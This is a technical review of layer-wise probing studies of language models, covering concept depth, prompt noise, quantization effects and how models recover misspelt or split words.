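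The raw accuracies give weaker support. A quarter of the way through the layers, Gemma-7B was ahead of Gemma-2B by less than 3 points on each of Cities, Counterfact, StrategyQA and the four emotion datasets, and slightly behind on Coinflip. LLaMA-13B had a clearer lead over LLaMA-7B on factual statements, with 0.985 against 0.930 on Cities and 0.763 against 0.684 on Counterfact.

Differences between model families can be larger than that. At a quarter of the depth, the probe for Cities scored 0.950 in Gemma-7B and 0.930 in LLaMA-7B, but only 0.806 in Qwen-7B, which caught up by the halfway point. Jin and colleagues also found that models of similar size reached similar peaks at different depths. The depth at which a concept appears therefore depends at least partly on the model.

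A sudden jump in accuracy can also be an artefact of the probe's cut-off. In LLaMA-7B, accuracy on the STSA reviews fell from 0.678 at the first layer to 0.513 at quarter depth, then rose to 0.847 at half depth, while the AUC rose throughout, from 0.744 to 0.913 to 0.954. The quarter-depth probe ranked the reviews well but gave nearly all of them the same label. A jumping point based on accuracy could easily fall where accuracy recovers, long after sentiment had become readable.

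A single layer is also a poor summary of where a concept forms if the concept forms gradually. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that a concept emerges over a continuous stretch of layers, and criticises reporting only the layer where two classes are furthest apart.

### Which datasets are hard?

Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on depth. Jin and colleagues could use the chat models' accuracies for this, and they say they ordered the datasets by accuracy. But they also define easy datasets as those on which probes do well in early or middle layers, and complex ones as those on which probes succeed only in deeper layers or not at all. That definition makes the finding that complex datasets need deeper layers true by construction.

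The paper's difficulty labels also don't match the chat models' scores. The models scored lower on CommonClaim (0.649) and Sarcasm (0.660), which the paper labels easy, than on StrategyQA (0.697) and Counterfact (0.713), which it labels complex.

CommonClaim is a hard dataset that probably looks easy because its labels are unbalanced. In LLaMA-13B, the first-layer probe's accuracy was 0.741, barely below the peak of 0.758, which makes it seem that the first layer already captures the concept. But the probe's F1 score, which combines how many of the positive claims it finds with how many of its positive answers are right, was only 0.034. The probe almost never chose the positive label, and it got three-quarters of the claims right by giving nearly all of them the more common answer. Its AUC rose from 0.62 at the first layer to 0.751 at half depth, which indicates that the shallow layers had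 not fully captured the concept. In Gemma-2B, where F1 and accuracy are nearly equal, accuracy also rose, from 0.582 to 0.671.

The results for sarcasm are harder to interpret. Probes scored 0.885 by a quarter of the way through Gemma-7B's layers, while the chat models were right only 66% of the time. One possible reason is that a probe trained on 4,800 labelled headlines can learn the house style of satirical news, while nothing prompts a chat model to use that style when it answers a question about sarcasm. If so, the probe and the chat models were effectively doing different tasks, and neither score is a good measure of how hard sarcasm is.

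Judging depth by a fixed threshold such as 0.7 can also make a concept that is merely harder to read look as if it appeared later. If two curves both start at 0.5 and rise evenly until layer 16, one to 0.95 and the other to 0.75, they develop at the same pace relative to their own peaks. But the higher curve passes 0.7 at layer 8 and the lower one at layer 13.

*Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations* (2026) suggests that harder concepts can appear in deeper layers. It varied the difficulty within one concept, how concrete a word is. Probes accurately separated the two extremes of the scale in shallow layers, but finer distinctions were harder, especially among abstract words. Across models, however, probe accuracy generally rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. This looks more like difficulty lowering accuracy than like difficulty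 moving the peak.

Jin and colleagues' results can be reanalysed without the circular sorting or the threshold. Here, the chat models' accuracy measures a dataset's difficulty. To measure how late a concept appears, we take the rise in probe accuracy from the first layer to the best sampled layer and calculate the share completed by quarter depth. A lower share means the concept appears later. In Gemma-7B, the share is 82% to 88% for IMDb, Cities and STSA, the three datasets that the chat models found easiest. It is about 70% for HateEval, 59% for Counterfact and 46% for StrategyQA. On Coinflip, the hardest dataset, probe accuracy had not risen by quarter depth. Sarcasm, at 85%, doesn't fit the pattern of lower shares for harder datasets, and probe accuracy on CommonClaim changes too little to tell whether it fits.

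This is fairly good evidence that hard labels appear in deeper layers than easy ones, and it is better than the paper's own argument. But the tasks differ in several ways besides difficulty. Coinflip has only 500 prompts, compared with 6,920 for STSA. About 400 of the 500 are used to train a probe with thousands of weights, and the other 100 to test it, so each Coinflip score has a standard error of 3 to 5 points. The Coinflip prompt also ends by asking for the answer, while the StrategyQA prompt contains a worked example and ends by asking the model to think step by step. At the end of the StrategyQA prompt, the model is about to start reasoning, so it has little need to represent the answer yet.

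Cities and Counterfact make a cleaner pair because both use the same instruction to judge whether a statement is true. In LLaMA-13B, the probe for Cities had completed 98% of its rise by quarter depth, compared with 85% for Counterfact. The gap was wider in Gemma-7B, at 88% and 59%. Obscure facts may take more layers to retrieve, but a single linear probe may also fit Counterfact's more varied statements less well, even at layers where the model has retrieved every fact.

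### Information that arrives and information that a model computes

An early rise in accuracy can mean that attention has carried words to the readout position, as happened with ambition in the experiments by Abdelwahab and colleagues. In their method section, Jin and colleagues don't name the position their probes read, but they do say where in each layer the probes read it. Their example for LLaMA is the normalisation step between the attention block and the feedforward network. Even the first-layer probe therefore reads a state that already includes the output of one round of attention.

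In Gemma-7B, first-layer probes already score between 0.67 and 0.74 on the emotion datasets, which contain film reviews, headlines and tweets. This may be because insults and words of praise give away part of the label, and a single attention block can gather them. Some of the rise in scores at later layers may also come from gathering these words rather than from computation.

In Cities, by contrast, individual words don't show whether a statement is true. "Tokyo" and "Japan" both occur in true and false statements, so only their combination matters. First-layer probes did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.444 in Gemma-7B and 0.463 in LLaMA-13B. By quarter depth, about 7 of Gemma's 28 layers and 10 of LLaMA's 40, accuracy was 0.950 and 0.985. To reach that accuracy, the models had to retrieve each city's location and compare it with the country in the prompt. The dataset that looks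 easiest therefore requires more than detecting individual words, and its "easy" rating mostly reflects how familiar the facts are.

For Coinflip, a model has to work out whether the number of flips is even, but counting words is enough to do better than chance. In the paper's examples, four people each flip the coin or leave it alone. If each choice is equally likely, a rule that answers yes whenever there are two or more flips is right in 11 of 16 cases, or 69%. A linear probe could follow this rule using only a count of the word "flips". Gemma-7B's first-layer score of 0.690 almost exactly matches the rule's accuracy, though with so few test prompts this may be a coincidence.

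Qwen-7B's best sampled score of 0.685 is no evidence that the model tracks the coin, because counting alone gives 69%. Gemma-7B at 0.880, LLaMA-7B at 0.915 and LLaMA-13B at 0.825 clearly exceed that baseline, and all three reach these scores between half and two-thirds of the way through their layers. Of the nine datasets, this is the clearest case of a label that needs several steps of computation and becomes readable late. LLaMA-7B's lead over LLaMA-13B also goes against the finding that concepts are easier to read from bigger models, although a gap of 9 points is not far outside the noise.

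### The middle layers or the later ones?

If each layer built more abstract concepts than the one before, the last layer should best represent what a text means. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layer by Layer* on 32 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for vectors that represent whole texts. The tasks covered classification, clustering and reranking (ordering search results by relevance). They compared every layer of several kinds of model, including the decoder-only Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which uses state-space layers.

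In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the model's training objective, which for a decoder is predicting the next token. This explanation fits the bell-shaped curves for StrategyQA and Coinflip. The last layer's hidden state at the end of a prompt only has to predict one token, which may have little to do with the label the probe is trained to predict.

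They also link the strength of the middle layers to compression, which they measure with prompt entropy. For a prompt with token vectors stacked in a matrix $Z$, the usual version is:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\text{tr}(ZZ^\top)}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, and $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If four tokens have identical vectors, everything lies along one direction and the entropy is 0. If the four vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the entropy is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. In decoder-only models, the entropy dips in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues interpret this dip as a sign that these layers discard low-level noise while keeping what matters for the task. They also gave models extreme inputs, such as repeated tokens, to see how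 the geometry changes.

The June 2026 study *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* disputes this account. It tested whether hidden states group sentences by meaning or by wording, using sets of three sentences. For the anchor "a young swan follows its mother", a paraphrase might be "the cygnet trails behind its parent", which keeps the meaning but changes the words. A distractor, "a young swan leads its mother", keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. A layer succeeds if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor, which would happen a third of the time with random points.

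The researchers ran the test at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and of two models trained to produce text embeddings. When they averaged hidden states over all tokens, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. When they used only the last token, it stagnated or rose slowly over the same layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and even there many errors remained on the harder of the two test sets. The movement of information to the last position can't fully explain this delay, because averaging includes every position at every layer.

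Training changed the later layers most. The curves of instruction-tuned models stayed close to those of their pretrained versions up to about half depth, then rose faster. The embedding models were almost perfect when a distractor named a different entity, but they still struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as colour, or the relation between two things. Later layers therefore don't always resolve the harder distinctions.

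Probes for identifying the input token were least accurate around the middle layers, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. On MTEB, scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity improved at first, fell in the middle layers and recovered near the top, usually peaking in the last few layers, though not always in the last one. The study places this dip at 40% to 60% of the depth, where prompt entropy is low and starting to rise. It concludes that a model's representations are most compressed there but not most meaningful. One of the embedding models had the dip even though its entropy stayed roughly constant, so compression alone probably doesn't cause it.

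Both studies give evidence against always using the last layer. Their results differ for the middle layers, and the choice of tasks may explain some of the difference. In the lexicality study, clustering and reranking, which are part of Skean and colleagues' average, showed no valley. Classification did, so the task mix can't explain all of it. The two studies also used different models, so settling the question would require a comparison on the same models and tasks.

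Jin and colleagues' curves show little sign of a valley at half depth, where their probes often do best. This may be partly because probes and distances measure different things. A probe can succeed by using one direction among thousands, while the distance between two hidden states depends on all of them. A probe can therefore detect whether a statement about Tokyo is true a quarter of the way through the model, even though shared words still largely determine which sentences lie close together.

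## Does noise in the prompt make concepts appear in deeper layers?

The claim that noise makes concepts appear in deeper layers comes from one small experiment in the appendix of the concept-depth paper. Jin and colleagues put a meaningless string before each prompt and found that probe accuracy rose at later layers than it did without the string. But the same pattern can appear if noise weakens the signal without delaying it. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

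### A meaningless string before each prompt

Jin and colleagues added either "aaa" or "bbb" to the front of every prompt. Each string had a 50% chance of appearing regardless of the prompt's label, so it gave no clue to the answer. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the closing instruction to judge the text. They show results for one model, Gemma-2B, on two datasets, the STSA film reviews and the Sarcasm headlines. They report that the noise shifts the accuracy curve to the right.

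The same appendix reports tests of quantization, which perturbs the model instead of the prompt by storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Accuracy rose at about the same rate with 16-bit as with 32-bit weights, but more slowly with 8-bit weights. From the two results, Jin and colleagues suggest more generally in their abstract that noise and quantization can delay a model's conceptual understanding until deeper layers.

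One model and one very mild kind of noise are limited evidence for that conclusion. The experiment didn't include longer strings or noise inside the review, so we don't know whether more noise would move the curve further. The paper also reports no error bars or repeated runs, and it doesn't give the size of the shift. Gemma-2B has only 18 layers, so a delay of one layer would be almost 6% of its depth.

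Sampling error alone could look like a small shift in depth where accuracy rises slowly from layer to layer. An 80/20 split leaves 1,384 test reviews for STSA and 1,200 headlines for Sarcasm, so an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 1 point. An error of that size looks like a shift of half a layer where accuracy climbs by 2 points per layer, but less than a tenth of a layer where it climbs by 18. If every layer's probe uses the same test prompts, an unlucky split can also lower accuracy at several neighbouring layers together.

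### Delay or weakening?

Suppose an accuracy curve for clean prompts covers eight layers. Noise could halve every layer's gain over chance, making the concept harder to read at every layer without changing the depth at which it develops. Or noise could shift the whole curve one layer later without lowering its peak.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | .50 | .52 | .60 | .78 | .90 | .92 | .92 | .92 |
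| Weakened | .50 | .51 | .55 | .64 | .70 | .71 | .71 | .71 |
| Delayed | .50 | .50 | .52 | .60 | .78 | .90 | .92 | .92 |

The jumping point is the first layer where accuracy rises by at least 10% over the previous layer. On the clean curve, this is layer 2, where accuracy rises 15%, from .52 to .60. On the weakened curve, accuracy rises only 8% at layer 2, from .51 to .55, so the jumping point moves to layer 3. It also moves to layer 3 on the delayed curve.

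A fixed threshold has the same problem. A better measure is the first layer where a curve reaches half of its own peak gain over chance. The clean and delayed curves both gain .42, so their threshold is .71. The weakened curve gains .21, so its threshold is only .605.

| Measure | Clean | Weakened | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping point | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| First layer at 0.7 or above | 3 | 4 | 4 |
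| First layer at half of the curve's own peak gain | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the last measure separates the two cases. It still requires a choice of baseline, because real curves often start above chance. For STSA in Gemma-7B, the halfway point of the gain is 0.718 when measured from chance and 0.802 when measured from the first layer.

The layer where a probe is most accurate doesn't reliably indicate where a concept appears. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes on Llama-3.1-8B peaked at blocks 14 to 17 on three natural-language benchmarks but at block 28 on a synthetic one. On the synthetic benchmark, AUC was 1.000 across several late blocks, so the choice of peak among them was arbitrary and isn't evidence that the model processed the task later.

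An average curve also doesn't show what happens to individual prompts. The weakened curve's final accuracy of .71 could mean that every review became harder to classify, or that half the reviews kept their accuracy of .92 and the other half fell to chance.

### Quantization can weaken a signal without moving it

More detailed evidence mostly suggests that quantization weakens the representation of concepts. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B at several levels of precision on factual questions. They used the logit lens to track the probability and rank of the correct answer across layers.

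With 8-bit weights, the curves nearly overlapped those of the 16-bit model. With 4-bit weights, the curves stayed close to those of the 16-bit model on facts that both versions got right. On facts that only the 16-bit version got right, the correct answer still emerged in the middle to late layers of the 4-bit model, but with a lower probability, and its rank improved more slowly. With 2-bit weights, the probability of the correct answer stayed near zero at every layer.

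Zhou and colleagues also used CKA to compare every layer of the quantized model with every layer of the original. In the 4-bit model, each layer closely resembled the same-numbered layer of the original. If quantization had delayed all processing by several layers, then layer 15 of the quantized model, for example, should have resembled an earlier layer of the original more than it resembled layer 15. A delay of one layer would be hard to rule out this way, since neighbouring layers resemble each other anyway.

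The 8-bit result conflicts with the slower rise in Gemma-2B, but the two studies differ in model, task and measure. The effect of 8-bit weights also varies between models. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that quantization usually lowered accuracy by 1–4%, but 8-bit Phi-2 lost 17% on IMDb film reviews. At 2.7 billion parameters, Phi-2 is small like Gemma-2B, so the slower rise could be real without applying to larger models.

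### Other explanations for the shift

Any text before a prompt can change the hidden states that follow, even if it isn't noise. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested this by accident in 16 models, by comparing prompts that began "The word" with prompts that began "In the word", before any question had appeared. Adding "In" raised a probe's ability to read the word's last letter from its hidden states by 0.041, which exceeded the study's 0.02 limit for a negligible difference. The addition changed the word's encoding about as much as asking the question first did. Without a harmless prefix for comparison, we can't attribute the effect of "aaa" to its being meaningless.

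Another possible explanation is that the noise changed the first token. Many language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, so a string added at the start could receive that attention instead. However, Gemma's tokenizer normally places a special start marker before the text. If Jin and colleagues kept this marker, it was still the first token when they added "aaa", which makes this explanation less likely.

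The string also shifts every later token by one or more positions. This probably matters little in Gemma, because its attention uses the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, and shifting the whole review leaves the distances within it unchanged.

The two random strings might also have given the probes noisier training data. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) used a very similar design, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the accuracy of unsupervised methods on sentiment fell to 50%. Most of them detected the random word instead, because it caused the most prominent difference between the hidden states. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeated the test and found that the main direction of variation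 tracked the random word until the researchers normalised the hidden states within clusters.

The random word affects a probe trained with labels much less. Farquhar and colleagues report that logistic regression still worked well, although they measured it only on the training data. This makes sense because the random word doesn't help predict the label, so a linear probe can give the word's direction almost no weight. In the concept-depth experiment, the string also came at the start of the prompt, far from the end. Noisier training data therefore probably explains little of the shift, unless the two strings change the direction in which the model encodes sentiment.

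The prompts used to train the probes also matter. Jin and colleagues don't specify whether they trained new probes on the noisy prompts or reused probes trained on clean ones. A probe trained on clean prompts can fail on noisy ones because the noise has shifted the hidden states, even if the label is still easy to decode from them. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found such a failure in a probe that detects malicious prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. With the cut-off set to allow 1% false alarms, a few typing errors lowered the share of malicious prompts it caught from 97.4% to 85.4%. Training the probe on perturbed examples reduced this drop from 12.0 to 3.7 percentage points.

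Reading the hidden state further from the noise should reduce this problem somewhat. In the same study, the change caused by a typo fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Adding a short fixed text after the user's message, and reading the hidden state there, cut the probe's loss to 0.6 points. The STSA prompts already end with a fixed instruction of 28 words, and the review in the paper's example adds another 14, so the noise is 42 words from the end. If "aaa" behaved like a typo, its effect there should be small. But David and colleagues measured this decay only from layer 8 onwards in Llama, and an inserted string may behave differently from a misspelt word.

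### How an irrelevant prefix reaches the answer

*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) suggests how an irrelevant prefix could interfere without making concepts appear in deeper layers. It examined questions whose answers don't depend on the added words. Adding the prefix left the model's signal for the correct subject's attributes effectively unchanged, but the prefix positions contributed signals favouring words associated with the prefix. Attention then carried some of these signals to later positions.

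*The Intrusion Pathway* traced the effect of the prefix's identity to the information the attention heads transferred, with the attention weights unchanged. The correct information was therefore still present at the usual depth, but it competed with information from the prefix. This could appear as a weaker signal in probe or logit lens results. The string "aaa" has fewer associations than a real word, so it may compete less, and an ordinary word isn't necessarily a harmless control.

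### Other layer-by-layer studies of noise

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 took measurements at many layers under noise, but most of them didn't measure when a concept becomes readable. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured how far noise moves the hidden states. They applied six perturbations, including typos, scanning errors and homophones, to the inputs of five models, usually with 500 examples per condition. At each layer they averaged the hidden states over all tokens and calculated:

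$$\text{LRD}(l) = 1 - \cos\left(\bar{h}^{l}_{\text{clean}}, \bar{h}^{l}_{\text{noisy}}\right)$$

A value of 0 means that the clean and noisy averages point in the same direction. By the last layer, 34% to 60% of the initial difference had disappeared in Phi-3.5, and 21% to 51% in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the difference instead started small and grew with depth, with almost no recovery except for homophones.

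Model size also mattered within a family. Labiosa and colleagues compared the average difference in the deepest third of the layers with that in the shallowest third. The ratio rose from 1.59 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 2.90 in the 7B model and 4.10 in the 14B model. Results from one small model therefore can't establish how noise affects language models in general.

A large difference between hidden states doesn't necessarily make a task harder. On three further kinds of typo, the difference at the last layer was about five times as large in Llama-3-8B as in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama solved 87–90% of the maths problems it had solved without typos, compared with 60–72% for Phi. Hidden states can evidently change a lot in directions that have little effect on the answer.

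Some studies instead tested whether the noise itself is detectable. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well the last token's hidden state separated clean prompts from misspelt ones at every layer. The score divides the squared distance between the two group averages by the spread within the groups. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) trained logistic regressions at 17 of 32 layers to classify individual tokens as corrupted or clean. A layer that scores well on either test may still encode the concept clearly, just as the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts formed separate groups while sentiment remained readable.

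In *END* (2025), a linear probe separated noise from useful passages, and its performance stopped improving between layers 10 and 15 in both Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. That range is 31% to 47% of the way through the smaller model, but only 13% to 19% of the way through the larger one, which has 80 layers. The larger model therefore detects noise earlier if depth is measured as a fraction of the stack, but not if it is measured by layer number.

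*Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the right design, although its prefix was an instruction to reason, not random noise. The study fitted probes at each layer to hidden states from the same prompting condition that it tested. The prefix disrupted the models' answers but didn't remove the information from the hidden states. Probe accuracy rose in the late layers, where the gap between prompts with and without the prefix also widened. As a check, shuffling the hidden states between examples lowered the probe's accuracy from 86.25% to 33.75%.

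*PAIR* (2026) reports that hidden-state probes had a lower AUC when the earlier steps of an AI agent's work were contaminated. AUC fell less for probes that used attention patterns. A lower AUC again shows that a label became harder to read, but not that it appeared in a deeper layer.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would give the same prompts several kinds of prefix:

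1. No prefix.
2. Random strings of 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens, drawn separately for each prompt.
3. One fixed random string for all prompts at each of these lengths.
4. Several neutral, ordinary texts, matched in length to the random strings.

The random strings would show whether more noise has a larger effect. The fixed strings would remove the variation between prompts, and the neutral texts would show the effect of adding any text. Placing the same strings between the review and the final instruction would test whether the effect depends on their distance from the readout position.

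At every layer, the experimenters would apply a clean-trained probe and a retrained probe to the same held-out prompts. They could then fit the noisy accuracy curve to a scaled and shifted copy of the clean one:

$$a_{\text{noisy}}(l) \approx b + k\left[a_{\text{clean}}(l-s) - b\right]$$

Here $b$ is the baseline accuracy, $k$ measures how much of the gain remains, and $s$ is the delay in layers. In the worked example, weakening gives $k = 0.5$ and $s = 0$, while delay gives $k = 1$ and $s = 1$. Real noise could cause both. Interpolating between layers would allow fractional delays, and repeating the fit on resampled prompts and different training splits would provide error bars. The explanations predict different results:

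| Explanation | Clean-trained probe | Retrained probe | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model processes the concept later | Later | Later | Random strings cause more delay than neutral text |
| The signal is weaker | Lower, at the same depth | Lower, at the same depth | $k$ falls while $s$ stays near 0 |
| The clean-trained probe no longer fits | Lower or apparently later | Close to the clean curve | Retraining removes the effect |
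| Random strings make the training data noisier | Close to the clean curve | Lower or apparently later | A fixed string removes the effect |
| Any added text changes the hidden states | Changed | Changed | Neutral text has the same effect |

The models should include Gemma-2B, to repeat the original test. They should also include Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, because differences caused by noise shrink with depth in one and grow in the other. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 would help separate the effect of size from that of model family. The STSA and Sarcasm tasks would allow a direct comparison with the original result, and Cities and Counterfact would test whether noise delays harder concepts more than easier ones.

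## What happens from layer to layer when a word is misspelt?

When a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, the model often rebuilds the word in the early and middle layers, at the position of its last token. Typos seem to make this rebuilding fail more often rather than happen later. Even when the model clearly recovers the word's meaning, the hidden states near the typo can stay far from those produced by the correct spelling.

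### How early layers build words from pieces

Models also have to assemble correctly spelt rare words from pieces that may mean nothing individually. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which a tokenizer can split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these refers to north or east. They propose that models have an implicit vocabulary, which maps such sequences to word-like representations in early layers.

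Kaplan and colleagues tested whether Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, can distinguish words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, while keeping typical word endings last. At each layer, a classifier labelled the last token's hidden state using the four most similar training examples. Accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. Accuracy reached only 61% at the second-to-last token, even though that token also follows pieces it often occurs with. The model therefore seems to recognise complete words, not just familiar combinations of tokens.

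The model assembles a word from its tokens in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the word's last token attends strongly to its earlier tokens, and this attention falls by up to 90% in later layers. Feedforward networks then add a vector for the whole word to the residual stream. To test the second step, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and switched off the feedforward updates that matched the whole word, in only about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the hidden states fell from 85% to 18%. Switching off the same number of random updates had almost no effect.

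The model's answers also depended on these updates. When Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked for the capital, Llama2-7B was right 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 74% when they removed some random updates, and to 41% when they removed the updates that matched the country's name.

Other studies place the start of this process in the first layer. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-2's first layer favours nearby tokens regardless of what they are, which helps it gather the pieces of a word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examined twelve models and found that a few attention heads in layer 1 send a weak signal from the preceding token to the word's last token, where the feedforward network combines it with that token. Word building was concentrated in the first 6–30% of layers, or roughly layers 2 to 10 of a 32-layer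 model. The depth depended on how the model encodes token positions, not on its size.

### Typos halve the success rate at about the same depth

Kaplan and colleagues took words that the tokenizer keeps whole and either split each one into two to five random pieces or added a typo by swapping two adjacent letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. They then compared the last piece's hidden state with every vector in the model's embedding table. They counted the word as recovered if the closest vector was the original word's.

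| How Llama2-7B received the word | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered at some layer |
|---|---|---|
| Split but spelt correctly | Over 80% | 93.2% |
| Misspelt | About 40% | 66% |

Both curves began to rise after layer 4, peaked at around layers 15 to 17, and then fell, possibly because the model was switching from representing the current word to predicting the next token. The typo curve peaked at about the same depth as the other curve but was about half as high, which looks much more like weakening than delay.

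Splitting a word does delay its recovery, though. An intact word starts as its own embedding, so this test would recover it before the first layer, whereas Llama2-7B took about eight layers to recover split words reliably. A typo that splits a word therefore probably delays recovery too, but the wrong letter adds little to that delay. The comparison between typos and random splits isn't exact, because the random splits didn't have to produce the same number of pieces.

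A delay in building words could also make concepts appear in deeper layers. Jin and colleagues' probes could detect easy concepts about a quarter of the way through the layers, within the range where models build words. But Kaplan and colleagues tracked only the word's identity, so their curves don't show whether a concept such as sentiment would also appear later.

### Words fed in one letter at a time

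A more extreme test is to give the model every word as separate characters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, using three chat models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they found the five vocabulary entries that best matched each character's hidden state. They counted an original token as recovered if it appeared in any of these lists. A stricter version, which searched only the lists for the token's own characters, supported the same conclusions.

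These are their results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Loss with single characters | Tokens recovered at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 35.8 points | 69.9% |

Qwen recovered the fewest tokens but lost the least accuracy, so the best-layer score is a poor predictor of which model family handles misspellings best. Within a family, larger models recovered more tokens in early layers and lost less accuracy. The loss fell from 24.5 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 2.3 in the 7B model.

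The layer at which the original tokens become recoverable seems to matter more for accuracy than the total number recovered. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in early layers, and most of the rest became recoverable only in the middle to late layers. Yang and colleagues removed each original token's direction from the hidden states of its characters, from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers, but changed little when it started after most tokens had become recoverable.

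Llama's answer mostly depends on the few single-character words it recovers early, although a readability curve alone would suggest that it processes such words late. Attention between the characters of a word also matters in the early layers. When Yang and colleagues blocked it in the first five layers, recovery fell in all three models.

### Scrambled letters and the role of context

Readers can often recognise a word when its inner letters are out of order, as in "relatinioshp". In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters on such words, using 7,556 passages. Each target word had at least ten letters and was a single token when spelt correctly. At every layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the hidden state of the correctly spelt word and that of the scrambled word's last token.

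The model's states for the original word and its scrambled version were unrelated before the first layer and generally became more similar with depth. When a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, the similarity was close to 1 by the last layer. When all of them were scrambled, it reached only about 0.5. In the 70B model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words fell again in later layers. Wei and colleagues interpret this as the model treating the scrambled words as different words from the originals.

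Context made surprisingly little difference. Replacing all the other words in the sentence with underscores barely changed the curves, even for fully scrambled words. Kaplan and colleagues also found that recovery was only slightly lower without context. Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, only the preceding words could have helped.

English spelling may explain part of this. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti, 2025) proposes that few English words become identical when the order of their inner letters is ignored. The exceptions, such as "form" and "from", tend to occur in very different contexts. Training BERT on scrambled text did less harm than expected. If the letters nearly always identify the word, a model needs little context to recover it.

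Wei and colleagues also found that the last token of a scrambled word directs more attention to the word's own tokens as scrambling increases. They interpret this as extra processing of the word's form. But scrambling also splits a one-token word into several tokens, and they summed the attention over all of them, so some of the increase may come from the split. A control with correctly spelt but split words would show how much.

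### Typo neurons

Tsuji and colleagues used such a control to look for components that respond specifically to wrong letters. They studied ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the dictionary definitions from which it could name the right word when the definition had no typos.

A neuron here is one of the intermediate values inside a feedforward network. Tsuji and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the altered words and the answer, then scored it as follows:

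$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}}, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.3 on clean text, 0.7 on split text and 0.9 on text with typos. Its score is 0.2, because splitting the word accounts for the other 0.4 of the increase. The 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores are the typo neurons.

Setting their output to zero lowered accuracy on misspelt definitions in every model. Switching off the same number of random neurons usually did much less harm. Here are five of the ten models:

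| Model | Typos, nothing off | Typos, random neurons off | Typos, typo neurons off | Clean text, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 87% | 73% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 94% | 91% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 61% | 46% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 93% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96% | 96% | 85% | 93% |

All models scored 100% on clean text with nothing switched off, because of how Tsuji and colleagues chose the definitions. In seven of the ten models, switching off the typo neurons lowered the score on clean text by at least as many points as on misspelt text. The other three were all Qwen models. Most of these neurons therefore can't be dedicated to correcting spelling, and Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the neurons also process general grammar and word structure.

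With one typo, the Gemma models had many typo neurons in the first fifth of their layers, the Llama and Qwen models had many in the last fifth, and all of them had many in between. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the early and late layers repair typos using nearby tokens and can partly substitute for each other, while the middle layers use the wider context. With 16 typos, the share of typo neurons in Gemma's late layers grew, which they take as evidence that the balance between early and late layers can shift.

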